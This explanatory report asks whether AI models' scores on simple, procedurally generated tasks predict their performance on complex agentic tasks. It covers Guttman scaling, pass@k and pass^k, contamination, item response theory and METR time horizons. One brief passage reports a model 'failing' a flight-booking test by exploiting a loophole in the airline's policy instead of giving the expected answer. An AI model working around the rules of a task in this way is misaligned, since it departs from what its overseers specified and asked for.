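# Does competence on simple procedural tasks predict complex task performance in AI?

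## What would it mean for simple tasks to predict complex ones?

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do. Evaluators of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a collection of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. Some benchmarks consist of short questions that a model answers in one go and a program scores immediately. Others set tasks that would take a person hours, such as repairing software or reproducing the results of a research paper. Evaluators would like to use the short questions to predict how a model will do on the long tasks. Many assume they can, because a model presumably has to master simple things before hard ones.

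Simple tasks are attractive as predictors mainly because they cost less to run. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of a single item for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An item of HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming exercises, costs about $0.004. An item of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source Python projects, costs $1.19, roughly 300 times as much. Repairing one of these faults can take dozens of steps, and each step calls the model at least once. For newer models, one pass through SWE-bench Verified costs between $715 and $935, according to figures collected in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Research tasks cost even more. One run of PaperBench, in which a model has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

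Repeating runs multiplies these costs. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, and Hugging Face calculates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Evaluators can trim the computation for a question-and-answer benchmark by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but for benchmarks of longer tasks the factor is only 2 to 3.5. Because trimming saves so little on these longer benchmarks, there is interest in replacing them with cheaper tests of a different kind.

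### Simple, short and easy

A procedural task, such as adding a column of numbers, is one that a solver completes by applying known rules step by step. A complex task calls for several abilities at once, and the solver has to work out which procedure to use. Competition programming problems are an example. Song and colleagues write that LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of such problems, requires abilities including planning, reasoning, code generation and error recovery.

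In an agentic task, the model also takes many actions with tools in an environment and reacts to the results. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a function in a public code library returned file paths with backslashes instead of forward slashes. By step 20, the agent had written a script that reproduced the bug. At step 23, it fixed the bug by changing one line, and it kept testing until step 45.

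"Simple", "short" and "easy for people" are different properties, and a task can have any of them without the others. Adding up a thousand numbers is simple but long. Recognising a friend in a photograph is quick and easy for most people, but nobody can write down the rules for it. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports testing 23 language models on small tasks that behavioural economists give to experimental subjects. The models averaged 100% on addition, which economists have traditionally regarded as mentally demanding, but struggled to count the zeros in a grid, which people find less demanding. An evaluator who picks a test because a child could do it may therefore learn more about how a model reads a grid than about how it reasons. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) starts from the same puzzle, that models solve complex problems but often fail on ones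 that seem simpler.

### Three claims under one sentence

"Simple tasks predict complex ones" can mean that models that score higher on simple tasks also score higher on complex ones. This is a claim about correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1, the scores plotted against each other lie on a rising straight line, and at 0 they have no linear relation. Song and colleagues build on this claim by looking for cheap items on which many models' results track the same models' agentic scores, then fitting an equation that predicts the agentic scores from those results.

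The claim that simple tasks predict complex ones can also be about individual models. It then assumes an ordered hierarchy, in which tasks have a fixed order of difficulty and a model that solves a harder task also solves every easier one. A hard-to-easy inconsistency, where a model solves a harder task but fails an easier one, violates this assumption.

Composition is the stronger idea that an evaluator can calculate success on a complex task from success on its parts, usually by multiplying their success rates. If a model gets each of a task's five steps right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it should complete the task 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

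Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. For example, suppose four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90% on simple items and 20, 30, 40 and 50% on complex ones. The correlation is exactly 1, but there is no ordered hierarchy, because the best model fails a tenth of the simple items while solving half of the complex ones. If each complex task consisted of five such simple steps, multiplying the success rates would give 8, 17, 33 and 59%, which is too low for the three weaker models and too high for the best.

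Suppose that every model gets every simple item right, that the models solve between 10 and 60% of the complex items, and that any model that solves more of them also solves every item the weaker models solve. The order is perfect, but the simple scores do not vary, so no correlation can be computed, and multiplying them predicts 100% on the complex items for every model. Addition is a real example of a simple test that cannot separate models, since 23 models averaged 100% on it.

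For composition alone, take a task with two independent parts:

| | Part A | Part B | Average of the parts | Whole task (A × B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 80% | 55% | 24% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Although the calculation is exact, the model with the best average on the parts does worst on the whole task. The parts also have no common order of difficulty, since part B is harder for Model 1 and part A is harder for Model 2.

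### The Guttman scale

The social scientist Louis Guttman gave the ordered hierarchy an exact form in *A Basis for Scaling Qualitative Data* (1944). His method came out of research on morale in the United States Army and was usually applied to yes-or-no questions about an attitude. The questions form a scale if they can be sorted from weak to strong so that everyone who says yes to one question also says yes to all the weaker ones. A researcher can then work out each of a person's answers from their total number of yeses. Guttman charted the sorted answers in a scalogram. *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998) explains that the original chart had a column for each possible answer and showed a parallelogram, while later users gave each question one column and looked for a triangle.

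With four invented models and four tasks, a perfect scale looks like this (1 is a pass, 0 a failure):

| | Add a column of numbers | Write a short function | Solve a competition problem | Repair a code repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model with a total of 2 has passed only the first two tasks. In the next table, the only change is that Model B fails the addition.

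| | Add a column of numbers | Write a short function | Solve a competition problem | Repair a code repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models B and C now have the same total but different abilities. An evaluator who had seen only the failed addition would have been wrong about two of Model B's three other results.

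Real answers seldom fit perfectly, so researchers measure how well they fit with a coefficient of reproducibility, which is 1 minus the share of results that are errors. The most lenient count finds one error in the second table's sixteen results, for a coefficient of 0.94. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) gives a definition that counts both the missing easy pass and the unexpected hard pass as errors, which lowers the coefficient to 0.875. The table therefore meets the conventional threshold of 0.90 under the first count but not the second. That threshold is not very demanding. The social psychologist George Gaskell (1996) gives Guttman's recommended minimum as 0.85 and notes that 100 random responses to six questions can reach 0.89.

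An apparent scale can also result from the choice of items. Wilkins (1962), in *Factor Analysis and Multiple Scalogram Analysis*, points out that an item nearly everyone passes, or nearly everyone fails, will form a scale with almost any other item, even an unrelated one. This matters for AI benchmarks because if all models can add, then every model that can repair software can also add, but that is no evidence that repairing software depends on addition.

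Guttman also held that a set of questions may form a scale for one population but not for another. On Gaskell's reading, two such populations differ in kind, not only in degree, so one cannot compare them on a single scale. School arithmetic may well form a scale among pupils, since a child who can subtract can normally add, but whether it does so among language models has to be tested separately. Later statistical models, such as item response theory (IRT), replace Guttman's strict rule with a probability of success that rises with ability.

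### What counts as a pass

The tables above contain a single 1 or 0 for each model and task, but language models do not give the same result every time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified under identical settings. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Evaluators use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. The two are the same when k = 1. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts. Over three attempts, its chance of succeeding every time is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98%.

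In practice the evaluator does not know the true rate and estimates both measures from m recorded attempts at a task, c of them successful:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With five successes in ten attempts and k = 3, pass@3 is 1 − 10/120, or 92%, and pass^3 is 10/120, or 8%. Putting the observed success rate, p = 0.5, into 1 − (1 − p)³ gives 87.5%, an example of the underestimate that *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns about. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) later proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service conversations.

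The choice of success measure can turn a strong result into a weak one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or arranging an employee's access to an application. Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% success rate on a single attempt (pass@1), but solved only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts (pass^20). Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

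Mixing the measures can create a false hard-to-easy inconsistency. A model might succeed in 90% of its attempts at a simple task and 30% at a complex one. Its pass^20 on the simple task (the chance that all 20 attempts succeed) is then 12%, while its pass@20 on the complex task (the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds) is above 99%. A claim that a model "can" do the hard task but "cannot" do the easy one needs the same measure and number of attempts for both tasks.

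### Two inferences from a simple test

Suppose an evaluator has settled on one measure and run one simple and one complex task on 100 models, with these invented results:

| | Complex task passed | Complex task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task passed | 20 | 50 |
| Simple task failed | 0 | 30 |

All 30 models that failed the simple task also failed the complex one, while 20 of the 70 that passed the simple task passed the complex one. Reliably inferring failure from failure requires the lower left cell to be empty, meaning that every model that passes the complex task also passes the simple one. This is the same ordered hierarchy as before. Reliably inferring success from success requires the upper right cell to be empty, which a Guttman scale does not guarantee. In the perfect scale above, Models C and D would both be in that cell if the two tasks were addition and repository repair.

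A correlation is a poor guide to the number of models in either cell. In this table it is only 0.33, even though every model that failed the simple task also failed the complex one. This is because, as Wilkins explains, the usual coefficient for yes-or-no results can reach 1 only if both items have the same pass rate. If the four cells held 45, 5, 5 and 45 models instead, the correlation would be 0.8, but one in ten of the models that failed the simple task would have passed the complex one.

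The evidence for the two inferences comes from different models. To check whether passing the simple test predicts passing the complex one, an evaluator runs the more expensive complex test on models that passed the simple one, as most evaluators already do. To check whether failure predicts failure, the evaluator has to run the complex test on models that failed the simple one. Anyone who uses the simple test as a filter never does this, and so never sees the exceptions. Even if 30 such models all failed the complex test, the true exception rate could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that assumes the 30 results are independent, which results for models from a few related families are not. A company choosing a model to do a job is most at risk from models that pass the simple test but fail the complex one (the upper right cell), while a safety team that treats failure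 on the simple test as reassurance is most at risk from models that do the reverse (the lower left).

Some of the failures in such a table will come from flaws in the test. In Anthropic's experience, when a leading model never solves a task over many attempts, the task is most often broken. The company also describes a flight-booking task that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Such an error is especially awkward in a simple test, because it puts a capable model in the bottom row and wrongly suggests that the model will fail complex tasks too.

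## What do procedurally generated tests measure, and can training contaminate them?

A procedurally generated test avoids some of these flaws because a program writes every question and computes the correct answer. Such tests are also meant to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. A model trained on a question may recall the answer, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would do on a new one.

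### How a program makes and marks a question

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, published a library of more than 100 programs that write questions, called generators. Each generator has settings, or difficulty parameters, that control what its questions look like. These are the settings for two of the simplest tasks:

| Task | Setting | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
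| Sort a list | How many numbers | 3 to 10 | 50 to 100 |
| | Decimal places | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| | Range | −100 to 100 | −500 to 500 |
| Add numbers | How many numbers | 2 to 6 | 5 to 8 |
| | Digits in each number | 1 to 4 | 4 to 6 |

Suppose an evaluator picks the easy setting for sorting. The generator draws a length between 3 and 10, say 5, and then draws five numbers, say 12.5, −40, 7, 88.31 and −3.2. It inserts them into a standard instruction and stores the sorted list (−40, −3.2, 7, 12.5, 88.31) as the answer. A second program, the checker, then compares the model's reply with the stored list.

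A starting number called the seed determines all the random draws, so the same seed and settings always produce the same questions. An evaluator can reuse them to give every model an identical test, or change the seed to generate a new one.

At the hard setting, the generator might draw 80 numbers. The sorting rule is the same, but the model has to keep track of sixteen times as many numbers. The two addition settings differ less in difficulty. A hard question might be 48,213 + 905,477 + 7,094 + 61,350 + 330,982, but it could also consist of five four-digit numbers, which is 20 digits in total and fewer than the 24 in an easy question with six four-digit numbers.

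Other tasks need more elaborate checkers. In the N-Queens puzzle, the solver places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and there are often many correct answers. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) computes every solution and accepts any of them. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) generates sets of arguments in which new evidence can overturn a conclusion, and discards any draft question that does not require the intended kind of reasoning. In half of its twelve tasks, the model has to change the argument so that a particular claim stands or falls. The checker applies the proposed change and recalculates which claims hold.

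### Scores at easy and hard settings

The largest families in Reasoning Gym are algorithms (32 generators), games (18) and cognition (14), where the solver must find a rule or pattern. The others cover arithmetic, algebra, geometry, graphs, logic, number sequences and code. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini had the best average at the hard settings, 63.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 40.3%. Between the easy and hard settings, o3-mini's accuracy fell by 72 percentage points on code, 34 on graphs, 33 on geometry and 26 on algorithms.

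The drop on code is based on only two generators. Some "hard" settings are also not clearly harder than the easy ones. The hard 4×4 Sudokus have 6 to 10 empty cells, while the easy ones have 8 to 12, and the two settings for full-size Sudoku are identical. The size of a drop therefore depends partly on how far apart the designers set the two difficulty levels.

BeyondBench has 44 tasks in three suites. The Easy suite has 29 tasks such as adding, sorting and counting, the Medium suite has number sequences, and the Hard suite has puzzles such as Sudoku. Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models, most of them on 1,000 questions per task variation and the commercial ones on 100. Among those with downloadable weights, GPT-OSS-120B did best, scoring 93% on Easy, 75% on Medium and 59% on Hard.

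Within a task, accuracy often collapsed at a certain size. Models that solved 80 to 90% of 4×4 Sudokus solved fewer than 10% of 9×9 ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Most models with downloadable weights did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. The procedure is simple, but *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and six take 63. But in puzzles where letters stand for digits in a sum, GPT-OSS's accuracy rose from 78% to 90% as the words got longer, possibly because longer words give more clues.

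*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks chosen to be tedious but straightforward for people. Models had to count words or letters in a paragraph, evaluate or negate logical formulas, solve word problems about people exchanging apples, and plan a trip within a budget. Most settings had 20 generated questions, and for several tasks a question counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded (pass@5). When the trip had to include 5 out of 10 cities, OpenAI's o1 solved every question and DeepSeek-R1 solved 90%. With 8 out of 20 cities, o1 still solved 75%, but R1 solved only 5%.

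Chance is very unlikely to explain a fall as large as R1's, but it may explain smaller differences. With 20 questions, a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%.

Malek and colleagues traced the failures to several causes. Small errors accumulated over many steps, and models overlooked relevant statements in long texts or lost track of several counts at once. On the larger logic and travel problems, they often guessed instead of working through the options. Unfamiliar wording also tended to make logic questions harder when variables had random 20-character names instead of single letters, partly because models miscopied the names. Most models found counting letters harder than counting words, probably because models process text in chunks that usually contain several letters.

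### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced those that produced the 2025 scores. In August 2026, *NOLLI* (Choi, Park et al., 2026) reported results for 7,500 generated puzzles in English and Korean. GPT-5.5 solved 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.8 78.3% and Gemini 3.1 73.6%. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Choi and colleagues adjusted the settings until one reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones.

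DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 45% of the tasks on ArgGYM, with 57.5% on the first five of fifteen levels and 35% on the last five. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested 15 models on arithmetic procedures, using 55,000 examples in total, and links failures to longer procedures and to steps that depend on much earlier results. So models newer than those of 2025 still lose accuracy at larger settings, although the decline now often starts later. A designer can nearly always find a setting at which a model fails, so a low score means little unless the reader knows the setting.

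A generated test can also measure something other than the procedure it is named after. Written Korean groups its letters into syllable blocks, and one NOLLI task asks the solver to split the blocks, shift each letter along the alphabet and put the blocks back together. When Choi and colleagues supplied the letters already separated, 12 models shifted them correctly 98% of the time on average. When the models had to split the blocks first, average accuracy fell to 27%. Low scores on the full task therefore mostly reflected trouble with Korean spelling rather than with the shifting rule.

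### How likely is an exact match?

For a fixed benchmark, contamination is hard to avoid. If *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen piece of training text matches one of the test questions, and the training data contain *N* such pieces, then

chance of at least one match = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−*qN*)

Srivastava and colleagues consider 10,000 test questions out of a trillion (10¹²) possible ones, with 10¹¹ pieces of training text. Here *q* is 10⁻⁸ and *qN* is 1,000, so a match is practically certain. The formula assumes independent draws, and the example also assumes that every question is equally common. Real training data contain many copies of popular material, so a match with a well-known question is even more likely.

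A generator can produce so many different questions that a new one is unlikely to be in the training data. BeyondBench's arithmetic questions use lists of 8 to 64 whole numbers between −1000 and 1000, which allows more than 10¹⁵ different questions. If the training data contain fewer than 10¹² items, the chance that a newly generated question is among them is below 10¹²/10¹⁵, or 1 in 1,000.

Under that bound, a test of 1,000 questions could still contain up to one match on average. The true chance of a match is far smaller for these lists. Each number has 2,001 possible values, so there are 2,001⁸, or about 2.6 × 10²⁶, possible lists of eight numbers. Even if the training data contained 10¹² different eight-number lists, the chance that a new list would match one of them would be about 4 in 10¹⁵.

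The argument is weaker for some tasks. For N-Queens and one type of logic puzzle, Srivastava and colleagues say only that there are more than 10¹² possible questions, so the same division gives no useful bound. Very easy settings offer even less protection. For example, there are at most 100 ways to add two one-digit numbers, and any large collection of text will contain all of them.

The argument also assumes that nobody has deliberately put the test into the training data. BeyondBench's code and the seed for its main results (42) are public, so anyone who runs the code with that seed and the same settings gets the original test. ArgGYM includes a published set of 1,440 questions, which keeps comparisons between models fair but can leak like any other fixed benchmark. To guard against this, an evaluator can use a new seed and keep it secret until the models have been tested.

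When Srivastava and colleagues let GPT-5 search the web, its score rose by 16 points on MATH500, a fixed set of mathematics problems, but by less than 2 points on BeyondBench's Hard suite, whose questions are generated. The answers to the generated questions were evidently not online.

### Training on the same generator

A new seed does nothing to stop a model from practising on other questions of the same kind. One might call this generator-level contamination, as opposed to contamination by exact questions. Srivastava and colleagues tested its effect directly. They generated 66,000 questions with seed 123, trained five models on them, and then tested the models with seed 42. The table compares one of these models, the small Qwen2.5-7B, with two much stronger ones that had no such training from the authors:

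| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6% | 30.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 89.2% | 68.4% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5% | 46.2% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 54.3% | 29.1% |

After training, the small model matched GPT-4o on the Easy and Hard suites and scored well above it on the Medium suite. Its reported overall score rose from 36.1% to 57.4%, although the three trained scores in the table average 62%. Training on only a fifth of the training questions raised the overall score to 48.7%. The model improved about as much by imitating correct answers as by receiving a reward for each one.

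Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is not contamination, because a model that learns a general method from similar problems has learned what the benchmark is supposed to measure. They also point out that training the same model directly on the test questions of MATH, a fixed benchmark, raised its score much more, from 52% to 98%.

This is a good defence if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can sort lists, since a model that learned to sort by practising can still sort. It is less convincing if the evaluator wants to use sorting to predict performance on other tasks. The training questions contained nothing about law, medicine or software repair, so there is little reason to think that the small model caught up with GPT-4o in those areas too. Simple scores can track complex ones across models when both depend on the same things, such as model size and breadth of training.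 Practice on one generator raises the simple score without necessarily changing the complex one, so simple scores are a less reliable guide to complex performance when only some of the models compared have had this practice.

Outsiders usually cannot tell which models have trained on procedurally generated tasks. Reasoning Gym was designed mainly for training, and its generators are free to download. ArgGYM is also a training tool. Deveci and colleagues used its checkers to reward correct answers from Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and the model's success rate on questions kept out of training rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. The section on learning composite skills covers how far such gains spread to other kinds of task.

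Evaluators can make test questions differ from training questions by more than the random seed. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which trains models on five Reasoning Gym generators, keeps the exact settings of its test questions out of training. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) goes further and tests models on harder settings and on task types absent from training, such as counting letters.

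| What is new in the test | Example | What the model may have practised |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | Train and test on lists of 20 numbers | The task, the wording and the length |
| The settings | Train on lists of 10, test on lists of 20 | The task and the wording |
| The type of task | Train on sorting, test on counting letters | Working carefully through steps |

New settings are not a complete safeguard either, because ArgGYM's test questions included settings and levels that the trained model had never seen. Evaluators need a new type of task to test whether a model can do more than it has practised, and they can choose one only if they know what the model was trained on.

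### When remembering a puzzle lowers the score

Contamination can inflate a model's scores, but it can also make the model fail an easy question. Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious. One original puzzle has an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, though proving this takes some mathematics. In the altered version there are 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

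All ten models did worse on the altered puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, and OpenAI's o3, which had the smallest drop, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. Many of the wrong answers repeated the solution to the original puzzle.

To test whether the models lacked the skill, the paper changed the setting of 64 of the easy versions but kept the logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. Every model tested on these did better than on the easy versions with the familiar wording. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%, while o3 went from 75% to 80%, a difference of only about three questions. The models could therefore solve some problems that they got wrong when the wording resembled a famous puzzle. *Phantom Recall* (2025) found the same pattern with 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles.

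Some 2026 models still have this weakness. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. The 100 human participants did better on the altered versions, averaging 80.5%, compared with 50.5% on the originals.

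The authors also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. However, they ran all nine models without extended reasoning (working through a riddle at length before answering), so the results may overstate the problem for models that use it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had by far the smallest drop even without it.

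Models are less likely to confuse generated sorting or addition questions with well-known ones, because there is no famous list of numbers to mix them up with. Confusion is more likely when a puzzle generator reuses the wording of a well-known problem. If a model fails such a puzzle, evaluators should try a reworded version before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

### When the model can run code

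Many models can now write a short program, run it and read the result, which changes what a generated test measures. To sort 80 numbers without tools, a model has to produce every number in the right order itself. With tools, it can write one line of code that works as well for 80,000 numbers as for 80, so the length of the list hardly matters. The test then measures whether the model recognises the task, writes correct code and copies the input and output accurately.

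In Srivastava and colleagues' tests, running code raised GPT-5's sorting accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The gains were largest on puzzles that require a long search or many moves, such as 9×9 Sudoku, where accuracy rose from 12% to 67%, and the Tower of Hanoi, where it rose from 34% to 78%. GPT-5 still failed many puzzles that a correct program would solve. Some models did not use the tools when they should have, gave them badly formed input or misread the output.

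Tools can also hide differences between models. Without them, GPT-5 scored 88% on the Easy suite and the much smaller GPT-5-nano scored 58%. With a calculator, code and web search, GPT-5 scored 97% and GPT-5-nano scored 96%. The scores with tools are almost useless for comparing how reliably the two models carry out steps by themselves.

Comparisons between models are misleading when only some of them have tools. BeyondBench's main ranking lists GPT-5 at 83.6% overall and GPT-OSS-120B at 76.0%, but only GPT-5 had tools. GPT-OSS-120B led 76% to 67% when neither model had tools, and both scored about 83% when both had them.

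## How is difficulty measured, and is it the same for people and models?

Designers of procedurally generated tests set the difficulty themselves, for example by making a list longer. These settings only allow comparisons within one task. Sorting 80 numbers should be harder than sorting 10, but list length cannot be used to compare sorting with fixing a bug in a code repository. Testing whether tasks of every kind form an ordered hierarchy therefore requires a common scale of difficulty. Evaluators build one either from the results of many models, using item response theory (IRT), or from the time people need for each task.

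### Difficulty from models' results

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of models that fail it, but that share also depends on how good the models are. An item that 73% of strong models pass is probably harder than one that 73% of weak models pass. Item response theory (IRT) accounts for this by estimating the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together.

The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. It assumes that the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) depend only on the gap between the two:

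P / (1 − P) = e^(θ − b)

Here P is the probability that the model passes the item, and e is about 2.718. Solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))) = σ(θ − b)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e on every item.

The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter version drops this assumption and gives each item a discrimination a:

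P = σ(a(θ − b))

If a is 0, every model has the same chance of passing and the item reveals nothing about ability. The higher a is, the more abruptly the chance of success rises around the point where θ equals b. Take a model with ability 1 that attempts an easy item (difficulty 0) and a hard one (difficulty 2):

| Discrimination of both items | Passes the easy item | Passes the hard item | Passes the hard item but fails the easy one |
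|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 7% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 2 in a billion |

The last column assumes that the two results are independent. At discrimination 1, about one such pair in 14 produces a hard-to-easy inconsistency by chance, even though the items have a fixed order of difficulty. Inconsistencies are therefore evidence against a common order only if there are more of them than the fitted curves predict.

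The bottom row is almost a perfect Guttman scale. The scale becomes perfect as a grows without limit, because P approaches 1 for items whose difficulty is below the model's ability and 0 for items whose difficulty is above it.

IRT guarantees the same order of difficulty for all models only if the items have equal discriminations. Suppose item A has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, while item B has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 0.5. A model with ability 0 passes A 12% of the time and B 44% of the time. A model with ability 2 passes A 88% of the time and B 68% of the time, so the item that is harder for the weaker model is easier for the stronger one.

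A program fits either version by searching for the values that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. Not every model has to attempt every item. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter version with results for only 51% of possible model-task pairs. But each item needs at least one pass and one failure. If every model fails an item, the fit keeps improving as the item's estimated difficulty rises, so the data give no upper limit. *BRIDGE* therefore left out the tasks that no model had solved in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. The same problem arises when every model passes an item, so IRT can show that addition is easier for current models than other tasks, but not by how much.

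### What the scale depends on

An IRT difficulty also depends on which models took the test, because models have trained on different tasks. If many models in the group had trained on BeyondBench's generators, as the small Qwen model did, the generated questions would appear easier relative to all other tasks. Only if the formula were exactly right would a different group of models yield the same difficulties, apart from a shift and a stretch of the whole scale.

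The mix of items also matters. Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while a similar analysis by the research group Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro first. Liu and colleagues suspect that different benchmarks explain the disagreement. Both analyses also assume a single ability. The section on whether scores reflect one ability or several covers versions of IRT that allow more than one.

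The units are partly arbitrary. The formula uses only the gap θ − b, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination doesn't change them either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, gives an example from Epoch AI's capabilities index, where GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch changed the scale.

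Even the relative size of two gaps depends on which curve is assumed. On the logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% takes one unit of ability, and so does going from 73% to 88%. On the Cauchy curve, another S-shaped curve that levels off more slowly, the second step takes almost twice as much ability as the first. Both curves put the models in the same order, and the essay argues that without an assumed curve, only this order can be recovered. IRT therefore supports claims like "task A is harder than task B" much better than claims like "task A is twice as hard as task B."

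### Timing people instead

Human completion time avoids some of these problems, because a minute is the same length whichever models an evaluator tests. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used it to define the time horizon. They work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Their formula is

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

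Here t is the time people take to complete the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and log is the natural logarithm. The slope β describes how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as IRT, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, but the difficulty comes from people's times instead of models' results, and each model has its own slope, whereas in IRT each task does.

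When t equals h, P is 50%. For any other success rate p, solving for t gives

horizon at p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is 12 × (0.2/0.8)^(1/0.6) ≈ 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. With a slope of 1, it would be 12 × 0.25 = 3 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in the length of task they complete reliably. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were close to the first example, at 12 hours for 50% success and a little over one hour for 80%.

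The current version of the method, Time Horizon 1.1, uses about 230 tasks. Of these, 66 are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from about a minute to many hours, and five are long machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

| Human time | Task |
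|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

A task has to be one connected piece of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. This requirement excludes jobs that are long only because they repeat something simple.

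To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. In the original study, 286 of 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR leaves the failures out of the average. If most people fail a task and the rest finish it in an hour, it therefore counts as a one-hour task.

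The times also depend on who does the work. On a few issues in METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. METR's "two-hour task" is thus closer to one that takes a newcomer two hours than one that takes someone who knows the project that long.

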